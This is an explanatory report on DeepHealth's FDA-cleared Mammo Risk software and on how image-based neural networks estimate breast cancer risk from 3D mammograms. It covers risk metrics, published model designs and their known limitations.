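# Mammo Risk, the FDA-cleared AI that predicts breast cancer risk from 3D mammograms

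## What the FDA cleared, and the background needed to understand it

Mammo Risk is software that uses a 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within three, four and five years. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and many women have one every year or two to check for cancers too small to feel. On 24 November 2026, the software's maker, DeepHealth, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared it. DeepHealth intends the software for women whose mammograms show no apparent cancer. Doctors can then consider monitoring those at higher risk more closely.

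The FDA cleared Mammo Risk through its 510(k) process, which is for devices it finds substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the clearance covers 3D mammograms, including exams that combine 3D and 2D images, from supported machines of several makers. The software uses images the clinic already has, so the woman needs no extra scan. The announcement also cites an estimate that 321,910 American women will be diagnosed with invasive breast cancer in 2026. Five-year relative survival (survival compared with that of similar people without the disease) is close to 100% for cancers found early and 34% for those that have spread to distant parts of the body. These figures are a reason to want a risk score, but they are not evidence that Mammo Risk leads to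 earlier diagnosis.

DeepHealth is a wholly owned subsidiary of RadNet, which runs imaging clinics. RadNet says it has 439 centres (*DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for Mammo Risk*), and in a 2025 press release, *Landmark Nature Health Study*, it described itself as the largest provider of outpatient imaging in the United States. Most of what is known about Mammo Risk so far comes from RadNet, which has a stake in its success because its clinics take mammograms and its subsidiary sells software that reads them.

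Mammo Risk is one of several DeepHealth breast products. The company's product page, *Breast Solutions*, also lists Mammo Dx, which marks suspicious areas on the images, Mammo Density, which grades breast density, and a tool that flags calcium in the breast's arteries. The page advertises a 21% increase in the cancer detection rate on 3D exams. That figure comes from a study of DeepHealth's detection workflow and does not measure how well Mammo Risk predicts cancer. Hall (2025), in *DeepHealth Unveils AI-Powered Breast Suite Mammography Software*, described an earlier package with a shorter forecast, which sorted women by their risk for up to two years. It is unclear whether Mammo Risk was developed from that function or is a new model.

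### What is missing from the public record

A search in early December 2026 found no FDA record of the clearance, so this report lacks the 510(k) number, the decision date, the list of compatible machines and the indications for use. The indications are the official statement of which patients and exams a device is for. They would show, for example, the youngest age at which a woman can get a score and whether women with implants or a past breast cancer can get one. The FDA often posts such records some weeks after a decision, so this one may still appear.

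The announcement describes Mammo Risk as cleared for 3D mammography, including combined 3D and 2D exams. Nothing public shows a clearance for exams that contain only 2D images. Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, wrote that the software predicts risk from 3D mammograms "as well as digital mammography", which a reader could take to mean that 2D images alone are enough. A footnote on DeepHealth's product page restricts 2D support to the European Union, but it is attached to the detection and density tools, so it does not show whether the restriction applies to Mammo Risk.

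There is even less evidence of accuracy. *FDA Clears AI Breast Cancer Risk Tool* (Yesil, 2026), a short article on a physician's own website, mentions a validation study of more than 65,000 screening mammograms from 10 American sites. Yesil writes that the software predicted risk well in Black women and in women with dense breasts, two groups in which prediction has been difficult. The article gives no accuracy figures and does not name the study, so readers cannot judge from it how accurate the software is.

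### In what sense Mammo Risk is the first

The FDA had authorised a tool of this kind eighteen months earlier. Connie Lehman, a breast imaging specialist at Mass General Brigham, founded Clairity in 2020. The company makes software called Allix5 and sells it as Clairity Breast. The FDA authorised Allix5 on 30 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. It used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Innolitics' *Allix5*, a copy of the device's FDA entry, gives the intended use as estimating the percentage probability of breast cancer within five years of a screening mammogram of both breasts.

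Mammo Risk is not the first image-based risk tool to pass FDA review. DeepHealth's claim to be first rests on Mammo Risk's use of 3D mammograms, since Allix5 works only on 2D mammograms that the machine has taken directly. *FDA Product Code SEZ*, a third-party copy of the FDA's listing for software that predicts future breast cancer, is consistent with that claim, as it contained only Clairity's device in May 2026. The copy doesn't cover the following six months, which is perhaps why Hall wrote that Mammo Risk is "reportedly" the first.

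A DeepHealth executive, Niccolò Stefani, went further and called it the world's first and only such software for 3D mammography. A US clearance cannot establish that claim for the rest of the world, and other groups, including researchers at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), are working on the same problem. The WashU team has built a five-year risk tool that reads 2D mammograms as well as images derived from 3D exams. It has the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, according to WashU's *AI-based breast cancer risk technology receives FDA Breakthrough Device designation*. The designation speeds up the agency's review of a promising device but does not permit anyone to sell it.

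American clinics have largely switched to 3D mammography, which limits the market for tools that work only on direct 2D images. A clinic that no longer takes those images cannot use such a tool. According to DeepHealth, more than 90% of US mammography facilities offer 3D. The share of exams done in 3D may be lower, because a clinic with one 3D machine may still send some women to an older one.

### How the images are made

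For a 2D mammogram, a technologist presses the breast between two plates, and an X-ray tube sends a short pulse through it to a digital detector on the other side. Fat lets most of the X-rays through and appears dark. Glandular tissue, connective tissue and tumours absorb more and appear light. The standard exam has four images, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle from the side. Each image flattens several centimetres of tissue into a single plane, so a tumour can be hidden by normal tissue above or below it, and two harmless strands of tissue that cross in the image can look like a lump.

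A 3D mammogram, or digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), reduces this overlap. The breast stays pressed between the plates while the tube swings through an arc above it and takes roughly nine to twenty-five low-dose exposures, depending on the maker. Structures far from the detector shift more between exposures than structures close to it, so the size of the shift indicates depth. To rebuild the layer 2 cm above the detector, for example, a computer slides the exposures over one another until everything at that height lines up, then adds them together. Structures at 2 cm come out sharp, while structures at other heights land in a different place in each exposure and smear into a faint background.

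Repeating this for every height gives a stack of slices, usually about a millimetre apart. A breast pressed to a thickness of 5 cm yields around 50 slices per view, or around 200 across the four views, compared with four images in a 2D examination. (Modern machines use more refined mathematics than sliding and adding, but the principle is the same.) The name "3D" slightly overstates the depth detail in the images. The tube covers only a limited arc, whereas a CT scanner circles the body, so the slices are sharp from side to side but much coarser in depth. A dense spot therefore leaves a blurred shadow in neighbouring slices. The FDA treats 3D mammography as a full examination in its own right. Its *TPLC*, a database that follows devices through their time on the market, defines the purpose of 3D mammography as producing images for both the screening and the diagnosis of breast cancer.

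Radiologists still want a 2D image, because it gives a quick overview and allows comparison with mammograms from earlier years. A clinic can take a separate 2D exposure during the same visit, which adds radiation, or have a computer make a synthetic 2D image from the 3D data. The computer projects the slices onto one plane and emphasises the features that a radiologist would want to notice. A synthetic image resembles a direct one at a glance, but its fine texture is different, and each manufacturer uses its own method.

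Radiologists have to get used to the differences between direct and synthetic 2D images, but these differences may be a bigger problem for software that bases a probability on patterns in the pixels. A pattern associated with cancer in one kind of image may look different in another, or be missing. A tool for direct 2D images therefore does not automatically work on synthetic ones, so the unpublished list of compatible machines matters. "From a 3D mammogram" can also describe two different designs, since software may analyse the slices themselves or only the synthetic image made from them. It is unclear from Hall's account which of these Mammo Risk does.

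### Breast density

Breast density is the share of the breast that appears on a mammogram as glandular and connective tissue rather than fat. Nobody can judge it by touch, and it has little to do with size or firmness. American radiologists sort breasts into four categories: almost entirely fatty, scattered areas of density, heterogeneously dense and extremely dense. The last two count as "dense", and nearly half of women screened fall into them. Since September 2024 the FDA has required clinics to tell every woman whether her breasts are dense.

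Dense breast tissue looks as light as a tumour on a mammogram and can hide one, so a radiologist is more likely to miss a cancer. Women with dense breasts are also somewhat more likely to develop breast cancer in the first place.

But in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Lehman called density alone "a very weak predictor of risk". She sells a competing way to predict risk, so her claim calls for some caution, but simple arithmetic supports it. A category that includes nearly half of all women cannot identify the few in a hundred who will have cancer within five years. Two women with the same density grade may also have tissue arranged in quite different ways, which a four-step grade doesn't record.

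### Detecting a cancer and predicting one

Most AI software for mammograms detects possible cancers by marking spots on the image and rating how suspicious each one is. The radiologist examines those spots and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. A biopsy can show within weeks whether a spot is cancer.

Risk prediction software analyzes mammograms in which the radiologist may have found nothing wrong. It gives one number for the woman as a whole and doesn't mark a spot that a doctor could examine or biopsy. Its accuracy can be judged only by following a large group of women for years, because one woman's outcome can't show that a 3% risk estimate was wrong, whether or not she develops cancer.

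*FDA Product Code SEZ* defines a class of software that gives health professionals a numeric probability, a risk category or both, for cancer arising after the date of the images. The definition excludes using the output to detect or diagnose cancer, inform its treatment or guide the reading of the examination. Clairity's tool follows this pattern. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* explains that it analyses the mammogram separately and has no part in the radiologist's interpretation. Judging by DeepHealth's description, Mammo Risk very probably belongs to the same class, but this still needs to be confirmed in the FDA's record.

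The distinction between detecting a current cancer and predicting a future one is less clear in practice than in the definition. If a radiologist passes a mammogram as normal and the woman is diagnosed fourteen months later, the tumour may have started after the mammogram, or it may already have been there but too faint or well hidden to notice. If a tool had rated her as high-risk, a five-year study would count either case as a correctly predicted future cancer. Researchers therefore try to exclude current cancers, meaning those already present at the mammogram and confirmed soon afterwards. Whether they do so can make a large difference to a tool's apparent accuracy.

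### What traditional risk models ask

Long before computers could estimate breast cancer risk from images, doctors estimated it mostly with questionnaires, and they still do. The best known is the Gail model, which Mitchell Gail and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute published in 1989. In its usual form it uses a woman's age and race, her age at her first period and first child's birth, how many of her mother, sisters and daughters have had breast cancer, and the results of any earlier breast biopsies. Each answer raises or lowers her risk relative to other women by an amount estimated from past data. The model combines these adjustments, applies them to the breast cancer rate for women of her age, and allows for the chance that she dies of something else first. The result is her probability of developing breast cancer in the next five years and over the rest of her life.

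The Tyrer-Cuzick model uses more information, including breast cancer in aunts, grandmothers and other relatives, their ages at diagnosis, ovarian cancer in the family, and the woman's height, weight, menopausal status and hormone treatment. It uses the family history to estimate how likely she is to carry a harmful inherited gene variant. Recent versions also use breast density.

The form gives a poor estimate when it is incomplete, which can happen because women don't know what their grandmother died of or because clinics don't ask. Yesil argues that clinicians often miss high-risk patients for this reason. Even a complete form can't distinguish between many women. Thousands of women of the same age had their first period at the same age, have the same number of children and have no relatives with breast cancer, so a model that uses only those facts must give them all the same risk. Much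 of the original data for the Gail model also came from white women, and researchers later had to build adjusted versions for other groups.

A more basic limit is that most women who get breast cancer have no striking family history. Lehman put the share at 85% in remarks reported by Healthcare in Europe, and said in the RSNA release that only 5 to 10% of cases are hereditary. Family history is still useful for predicting risk. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, suppose 1,000 have an affected close relative and a five-year risk of 3%, while the other 9,000 have a risk of 1.5%. The first group will have 30 cancers and the second 135. Family history doubles the risk in this example, but 82% of the cancers occur in women without it because there are so many more of them. A questionnaire that relies heavily on family history can therefore be of little use to most women, even if it is accurate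 for those with an affected relative.

Image-based tools are meant to fill this gap, since every woman who attends screening has a mammogram, whatever she knows about her relatives. Questions about family history are still useful, because a strong history is a reason to consider a genetic test, and a mammogram cannot show which gene variants a woman carries.

### How to judge a risk score

Such software estimates a woman's absolute risk, which is the probability that she will be diagnosed with breast cancer within a stated number of years. A five-year absolute risk of 2% means that about 20 of every 1,000 women with that score will be diagnosed within five years. Relative risk compares her risk with that of other women. "Twice the average" sounds alarming, but it means an absolute risk of 1% if the average for her age is 0.5%, and 5% if the average is 2.5%.

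Risks over several years are cumulative. Suppose a tool estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer at 1.0% over three years, 1.4% over four and 1.8% over five. Of 1,000 women like her, 10 would be diagnosed by the end of the third year, 4 more in the fourth and another 4 in the fifth. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer, because women already diagnosed stay in the count.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks women who develop cancer above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who develops cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. For example, if two women who developed cancer had scores of 3.0% and 1.5%, and five who did not had scores of 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.4%, 2.0% and 2.5%, there would be ten possible pairs of one woman from each group. The woman with 3.0% outranks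 all five women without cancer, and the woman with 1.5% outranks three of them. Eight of the ten pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Studies of the Gail model have generally found an AUC of around 0.6.

Breast cancer within five years is uncommon, so even a good ranking will usually give high scores to many women who are not diagnosed in that time. An AUC of 0.8 does not mean that the score is right about 80% of women. Of 10,000 women with an average five-year risk of 2%, 200 will be diagnosed. Suppose the 1,000 women with the highest scores include 60 of them, three times as many as expected by chance. The other 940 will not be diagnosed within five years.

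Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the cancer rates that follow. A score can rank women very well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score in the example with seven women were doubled, the two who had cancer would have 6.0% and 3.0%, and the healthy ones would have 1.6%, 2.4%, 2.8%, 4.0% and 5.0%. The order would be the same, so eight of the ten pairs would still be right and the AUC would still be 0.8. But if the original scores were correct, every woman would be told a number twice her real risk. Among 1,000 women whose real risk averaged 2%, a clinic would expect 40 cancers instead of 20. If it offered extra scans to everyone scoring above 3%, it would offer them to some women whose real risk was barely over 1.5%.

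A tool can also predict the right number of cancers without identifying which women are at higher risk. If it gave every woman the same 2% risk, it would correctly predict the total of 20, but its AUC would be 0.5. A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. If a tool predicts 2% for two groups of equal size whose true rates are 1% and 3%, the total is correct, but the prediction is twice the true rate for the first group and a third too low for the second.

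## How a neural network turns a 3D mammogram into a risk for each year

DeepHealth has not published the design of the network inside Mammo Risk. Imaging Technology News and Hall describe the software's inputs and outputs, but not the steps in between. A search in early December 2026 found nothing on whose mammograms DeepHealth used for training, or on how it checked the software's percentages against real cancer rates. Research groups have published these details for their own models, which show how such software can work, though Mammo Risk may work differently.

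*Towards Early Detection* (Dorster, Dorfner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates breast cancer risk for each of the next five years from a 3D mammogram alone. The team built it at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, from 161,753 screening exams of 50,590 women. The model's design follows Mirai, an earlier model for 2D mammograms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Massachusetts General Hospital. *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mirai and its way of predicting risk for several years at once. Connie Lehman, the founder of Clairity, was one of that paper's two senior authors.

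Both models are neural networks, which process numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through simple formulas to the next layer. During training, a computer compares the network's predictions with what happened to thousands of women and changes the weights slightly to bring the predictions closer. It repeats this many times, without anyone specifying which patterns in the breast matter.

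### From pixels to features

Dorster and colleagues used only exams with all four standard views, about 200 slices per exam. Their software first shrinks every slice to 518 by 518 pixels. If a slice covers 24 cm of detector, each pixel then spans almost half a millimetre, and the smallest specks of calcium can blur into the surrounding tissue. Mirai uses 2D images of 1,664 by 2,048 pixels, nearly thirteen times as many per image, but it processes only four images.

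Each slice then goes through an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it. Dorster and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder from Meta. It divides the slice into a grid of 37 by 37 square patches (1,369 patches) and describes each one with 768 numbers called features. One feature might be high where there is a sharp edge and another where the texture is coarse, but most don't match anything a person could name. Each patch's description also depends on the other patches, so a bright spot is described partly by what surrounds it.

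Meta trained DINOv2 on ordinary photographs, but it can still produce useful features for a mammogram because edges, textures and shapes occur in both kinds of picture. Dorster and colleagues kept its weights fixed. This saved a great deal of computing, because they could run each slice through the encoder once, save the features and do all further training on those. However, the encoder has not been adapted to breast tissue, and they expect that one trained for the task might do better.

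Yala and colleagues trained Mirai's encoder on mammograms from 56,786 patients. The encoder is a ResNet-18, a fairly small network of an older type that slides filters across the image to pick out local patterns.

### From 200 slices to one summary

A single view with 50 slices has 68,450 patches and more than 52 million features. A model with a separate weight for each feature would need far more examples of cancer than any hospital has. It would also have trouble with breasts of different thickness, because their scans have different numbers of slices. The software therefore has to reduce each view to a summary of fixed length, a step called pooling.

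For each view, Dorster and colleagues calculated the mean, standard deviation (a measure of spread), minimum and maximum of each feature across all the patches and slices. These four statistics for each of 768 features in four views make 12,288 numbers for the whole exam.

The mean alone could miss a small abnormality. Suppose a 5 mm abnormality covers ten of the 68,450 patches, and a feature has a value of 5 in those patches and 0 everywhere else. The abnormality raises the maximum from 0 to 5, but it raises the mean only from 0 to 0.0007, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between women. In real tissue, however, a harmless patch can also produce an extreme value. In the test, the version with all four statistics ranked women's five-year risk only slightly better than the version with the mean alone (an AUC of 0.800 against 0.794).

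Pooling also discards position. The summary contains the highest value of a feature but not where it occurred, so two unusual patches in neighbouring slices look the same as two at opposite ends of the breast. Dorster and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed statistics with attention, which lets the network learn how much weight to give each region.

Mirai already combines its views more flexibly than the 3D model. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, which receives the features of each view with a label for the breast and angle, so how it processes one view can depend on the others. The 3D model places its four summaries end to end and gives each number a fixed weight. If a higher value on the left than on the right raises the risk, the same difference in the other direction must lower it. The model therefore has no direct way to treat a mismatch between the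 breasts as a warning sign regardless of which side has the higher value. Such mismatches carry some information. *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction* (Mendes, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2D model by Donnelly and colleagues that bases its entire score on them.

Unlike the 3D model, Mirai can also use a woman's answers to the questions in the Tyrer-Cuzick model. Many hospitals don't collect these answers, so Yala and colleagues trained Mirai to estimate them from the mammogram and use the estimates wherever the real ones are missing. Using real answers did not significantly improve how well it ranked women by five-year risk.

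### From the summary to a risk for each year

Yala and colleagues trained one model to predict risk over three, four and five years. Training a separate model for each period would be simpler, but one could give a woman a 2.2% risk over four years and another 1.9% over five, which is impossible. The single model's last layer, which they call an additive hazard layer, prevents the predicted risk from falling as the period gets longer. In statistics, a hazard is the rate at which something happens among people to whom it has not yet happened.

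Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation*, give the standard formula for such a layer:

risk by year k = sigmoid(b + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ), with every h at least zero

The network calculates the baseline b and the yearly increments h₁ to h₅ from the summary of each woman's images. The sigmoid function converts any number x into a value between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where e is about 2.718. It gives 0.5 when x is zero and values close to 0 when x is well below zero. No increment can be negative, so the total inside the brackets never falls from one year to the next, and neither does the risk.

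Take an invented woman with a baseline of −5.0 and increments of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25.

| Year | Increment | Running total | Risk by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −4.70 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.30 | −4.40 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.20 | −4.20 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.30 | −3.90 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.25 | −3.65 | 2.5% |

Her risk is about 1.5% over three years, 2.0% over four and 2.5% over five. An increment of 0.3 multiplies the odds of cancer (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) by about 1.35, rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. It adds about 0.3 percentage points in the second year and 0.5 in the fourth, when her risk is already higher.

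Dorster and colleagues use a different formula in what they call a cumulative hazard layer:

risk by year k = 1 − e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ)

The layer multiplies the 12,288 numbers of the summary by one set of weights for each year, which gives five raw values. A function called softplus then makes each value positive. For example, it turns −4.7 into 0.009 and 2 into 2.13. The layer keeps a running total of the results, without adding a baseline, and the formula converts each year's total into a probability. Yearly values of 0.0091, 0.0032, 0.0027, 0.0052 and 0.0056 would give the invented woman the same five risks as in the table.

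The two formulas can thus produce the same predictions, but they start from different risks. At time zero, before any increments are added, the sigmoid version would give this woman a risk of 0.7% from the baseline alone. The version without a baseline starts at zero, and each h is approximately the risk for that year when the numbers are small. Neither difference makes one formula more accurate.

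Both formulas guarantee only that the predicted risk never falls from one year to the next. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) criticises additive hazard layers for computing the yearly risks in parallel. For instance, the layer computes the increment for year five directly from the images, without using the value for year four. The five risks can therefore rise steadily but too fast or too slowly.

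Mammo Risk's three forecasts don't show whether it has a layer of this kind, because separate models could also produce them, with a rule added afterwards to keep them in order.

### Learning from women followed for less than five years

To train a five-year model, researchers need to know what happened to each woman after her mammogram, but they often have less than five years of follow-up. If a woman had her exam two years ago and is still healthy, nobody knows yet whether she will have cancer by year five. Leaving out women like her would waste the most recent exams, which come from the newest machines, while counting them as healthy for all five years would make the network underestimate risk.

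Dorster and colleagues instead give each exam five labels, one per year, and a mask that marks which labels are known. The label is 1 if the woman has been diagnosed by the end of that year and 0 if not. A woman diagnosed in the third year has the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A woman who was scanned two years ago and hasn't been diagnosed since has 0, 0 and three unknowns. The researchers required at least one year of follow-up for healthy women and used a large language model to find diagnosis dates in pathology reports.

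The computer calculates a penalty only for years with known outcomes, and the penalty grows as the prediction moves away from the truth. If the network predicts a 2% risk and the woman remains healthy, the penalty is 0.02. If she has cancer, it is 3.9. The computer averages the penalties and adjusts the weights to lower the average. The woman with two years of follow-up therefore helps to set the weights behind h₁ and h₂. Because h₁ and h₂ are part of every later total, she also contributes to the five-year prediction, even though her own five-year outcome is unknown.

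But masking can make cancer look more common than it is. Suppose four in every 1,000 women are diagnosed each year, so the true five-year risk is 2%. Researchers follow 500 women for five years and find 10 cancers. They follow another 500 for only two years and find 4. Those 4 women count as known cancers at year five, because anyone diagnosed within two years has also been diagnosed within five. The other 496 women in the second group have no known outcome at year five, so the calculation leaves them out. That leaves 14 cancers among 504 women with known outcomes, or 2.8% instead of 2%.

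A stricter rule about follow-up doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *DBT-DINO* (Dorfner, Dorster and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same hospital group, used only exams with either five years of follow-up or a cancer within five years. This rule excluded women with shorter follow-up only if they had no cancer. In the resulting data, 6% of the exams preceded a cancer, well above the five-year risk of most women who attend screening.

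The choice of training exams also affects what a network learns to detect. Dorster and colleagues excluded mammograms taken less than six months before a diagnosis from the test data, but not from the training data. Of the 5,486 training exams that preceded a cancer diagnosis, 1,718 took place in the year before it. Many of the women examined in that year probably already had a tumour, so the model could have learned to recognise existing cancers as well as early signs of future ones.

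### Matching the outputs to real cancer rates

Dorster and colleagues had about 24 exams from healthy women for every exam that preceded a cancer. A network trained on this data unadjusted can achieve a low average penalty by giving almost everyone a low risk, and it may learn little about what distinguishes the women who develop cancer. Dorster and colleagues therefore showed the network equal numbers of exams from the two groups during training. Karimian and colleagues address the same problem by giving more weight to errors on the cancers.

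Both methods push the predicted risks far too high. Equal numbers make the odds of cancer look 24 times as high as they are in the full data set. A woman with a real risk of 2.5% has odds of 25 to 975. Multiplying by 24 gives 600 to 975, so the network would give her a risk of 38%. Dorster and colleagues seem to have had outputs in this range, because they set the cut-off for "high risk" at 30%. Hardly any woman has a real five-year risk that high. These outputs can rank women by risk, but a doctor couldn't quote them to a patient as probabilities.

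A tool that reports absolute risk also needs calibration, which converts the raw outputs into observed cancer rates. Researchers take a group of women whose outcomes are known and whose mammograms were not used in training, and measure the share who were diagnosed at each level of output. If 50 of 2,000 women with raw outputs near 38% were diagnosed within five years, the software should report a five-year risk of 2.5% for that output. In practice, researchers fit a smooth curve through many such comparisons, because any one set of women with similar outputs may include only a few cancers.

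For a network with a sigmoid, much of the correction can be a single subtraction. To undo a 24-fold increase in the odds, the software subtracts about 3.2 from the running total. The woman in the table would have had a raw five-year total of about −0.47, or a 38% risk, and the subtraction lowers it to −3.65, or 2.5%. Subtracting the same amount from every woman's total doesn't change their order or the AUC. If developers fit a separate curve for each year, however, they have to check that the corrected four-year risk never exceeds the five-year risk.

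Mirai's public software includes a calibrator that runs after the network. Dorster and colleagues report no such step, which is reasonable for a prototype they judged by how well it ranked women by risk. Calibration also depends on the women whose outcomes are used to fit it. A curve fitted at a hospital where 3% of women develop cancer within five years will give percentages that are too high at a clinic where 1.5% do, unless the images account for the difference.

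### Why 3D mammograms are harder to learn from

A 3D exam gives the network about fifty times as many images as a 2D exam, but only one outcome per woman for each year. A tumour 1 cm across may appear clearly in about ten of the 50 slices in a view. The label records only that the woman was later diagnosed, and does not identify the relevant slices or even the relevant breast. The network has to find the relevant patches among hundreds of thousands, with a few thousand cancers to learn from.

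With so few cancers, a network can easily overfit, meaning it fits accidental details of the training exams and then does worse on new ones. Even the simple final layer in Dorster and colleagues' best model has around 61,000 weights, more than ten for each training exam that preceded a cancer. They saw overfitting when they replaced the patch features with DINOv2's single overall description of each slice. To detect overfitting, they kept all of each woman's exams in the same part of the data. Otherwise the model could have scored well on the test by recognising breasts it had seen in training.

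A 3D mammogram is also difficult to process because it has less detail in depth than within each slice. Networks made for 3D data are often designed for similar detail in every direction. Those made for 2D images process each slice separately, so they lose information about how neighbouring slices relate.

Images also vary between machines from different makers. The X-ray tube of Hologic's Selenia Dimensions swings through about 15 degrees, while some Siemens machines cover about 50. A wider arc separates the layers of the breast better, so the same tissue looks different in the slices. Each maker also has its own method of reconstructing the slices. All the images in Dorster and colleagues' study came from Selenia Dimensions machines, so it can't show whether the model would work on images from other machines.

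A network can also learn to treat the machine as a sign of risk. If a hospital sends its higher-risk patients to one machine, more of that machine's images will come from people who later develop cancer, and the network may predict a higher risk for everyone scanned on it. Yala and colleagues tested for this by training a second network to identify the machine from Mirai's risk scores alone. When Mirai had no protection against this problem, the second network distinguished the machines with an AUC of 0.76. They then changed Mirai's training to penalise features that revealed the machine, and the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

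This protection covers only the machines in the training data, and Mirai's were all Hologic models. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai on mammograms of Mexican women taken with Hologic machines and with those of another maker, IMS. Its C-index, a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for when cancers occur, was 0.63 on the Hologic images and 0.55 on the IMS ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the gap may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test a model on every type of machine it will be used with. DeepHealth says Mammo Risk works with several makers' machines but has not published how it achieved this.

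More labelled cancers would help with all of this, but they take years to collect. Hospitals do have millions of unlabelled slices. Dorfner and colleagues adapted DINOv2 to breast images by continuing its training on more than 25 million such slices, from 487,975 views of 27,990 patients at Mass General Brigham. They called the result DBT-DINO.

This pretraining needs no diagnoses. The computer cuts pieces of different sizes out of one slice, and two copies of the network turn them into features. It then changes the weights of the first copy so that its features for one piece come closer to the second copy's features for another. The second copy's weights slowly move toward those of the first. To match features across pieces, the network has to produce features that reflect what the pieces have in common, such as the type of tissue, and depend less on where the computer cut them.

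Dorfner and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only a final layer for each task, so that any difference from the original DINOv2 would come from their pretraining. For risk, they summarised each view by the mean and standard deviation of its features and used the same kind of cumulative hazard layer as before. Their encoder was clearly better at grading breast density, with 79% of exams correct compared with 73% for the original. For five-year risk, its AUC was 0.78 compared with 0.76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

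One reason for the smaller gain may be how the researchers chose the final version of DBT-DINO. They saved the network at several points during pretraining and kept the version that graded density best, which came less than a third of the way through. A different version might have predicted cancer better. Another possible reason is that DBT-DINO was pretrained on single slices, so although it has adapted to how a 3D mammogram's slices look, it still processes each one without the slices above and below it.

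## What the software picks up: hidden tumours, breast tissue and change over time

A woman can get a high risk score for three reasons. She may already have a tumour that the radiologist missed. She may have tissue that has begun to grow abnormally but isn't cancer yet. Or her breasts may have lasting features, such as high density or a certain texture, that are more common in women who later develop cancer. More than one reason can apply to the same woman, and the three aren't sharply distinct. *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a tumour takes 5 to 20 years to develop before screening or symptoms reveal it.

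The reason for a high score affects what a doctor should do. A possible hidden tumour calls for further imaging now, such as an MRI scan. Cancers found between regular mammograms tend to be larger or more aggressive than those found at screening, according to RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* (2025). If the score reflects lasting susceptibility, one extra scan will probably find nothing, and closer screening over many years or preventive treatment makes more sense. Early abnormal tissue may call for both immediate imaging and these longer-term measures.

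Suppose two groups of 1,000 women all have a five-year risk of 4%, so the doctor sees the same figure for every woman. In group A, 30 women already have a hidden tumour and 10 will develop one later. In group B, 2 have a hidden tumour and 38 will develop one later. A perfect scan today would find 30 cancers in group A and 2 in group B. A perfect preventive drug would prevent 10 cancers in group A and 38 in group B.

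Mammo Risk forecasts risk over three, four and five years, and a three-year risk close to the five-year risk might suggest a hidden tumour. If doctors find all the hidden tumours within a year and the later cancers are spread evenly over the five years, group A's risk is 3.6% over three years, 3.8% over four and 4.0% over five, while group B's is about 2.5%, 3.2% and 4.0%. But DeepHealth has published nothing to show that its forecasts separate women in this way. The difference would also be clearest in the first year, and the shortest forecast covers three.

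### Signs of a tumour that is already there

Some of the earliest evidence comes from KARMA, a Swedish study that follows women who attend mammography. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (Strand, 2025) reviews this work by Eriksson and colleagues. A model that used breast density, age and body mass index predicted cancer over three years with an AUC of 0.63. Adding family history and hormone treatment raised the AUC only to 0.64. The researchers then added the masses and microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) that cancer detection software had marked on the mammograms, and the AUC rose to 0.71.

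The features that detection software looks for were more informative than the extra questions. Some of the marked spots were probably tumours that radiologists had missed, especially since the study counted only cancers diagnosed within three years. Others may have been harmless changes that are more common in women at higher risk. The AUC can't distinguish between these explanations.

Software trained only to detect cancer can also predict it fairly well. In a comparison by Arasu and colleagues, three detection programs had five-year AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.67 for Mirai, which Yala and colleagues trained to predict future cancer.

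MRI scans of women with high scores provide more direct evidence. Strand's group at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden used its own tool, AISmartDensity, on mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, and offered an MRI to women with scores in roughly the top 7%. Of the 559 who had the scan, 36 had cancer, or 64 per 1,000. A Dutch trial that chose women for their extremely dense breasts found 16.5 per 1,000. A high score was therefore a much better guide to hidden tumours than density, although the MRI found no cancer in 94% of the women scanned. Other tools may not do as well, because Strand's group designed AISmartDensity partly to detect signs of cancer and tissue that could hide it.

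Researchers can also leave early diagnoses out of a test and see how far the AUC falls. Wang and colleagues did this with a single-exam model based on Mirai's design and with their own model, MTP-BCR, which uses the current exam and up to five earlier ones. They tested both on 6,311 exams from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and 24,697 from Sweden, all 2D.

| Cancers counted | AUC, single exam | AUC, MTP-BCR |
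|---|---|---|
| Dutch exams, years 1 to 5 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Dutch exams, years 2 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
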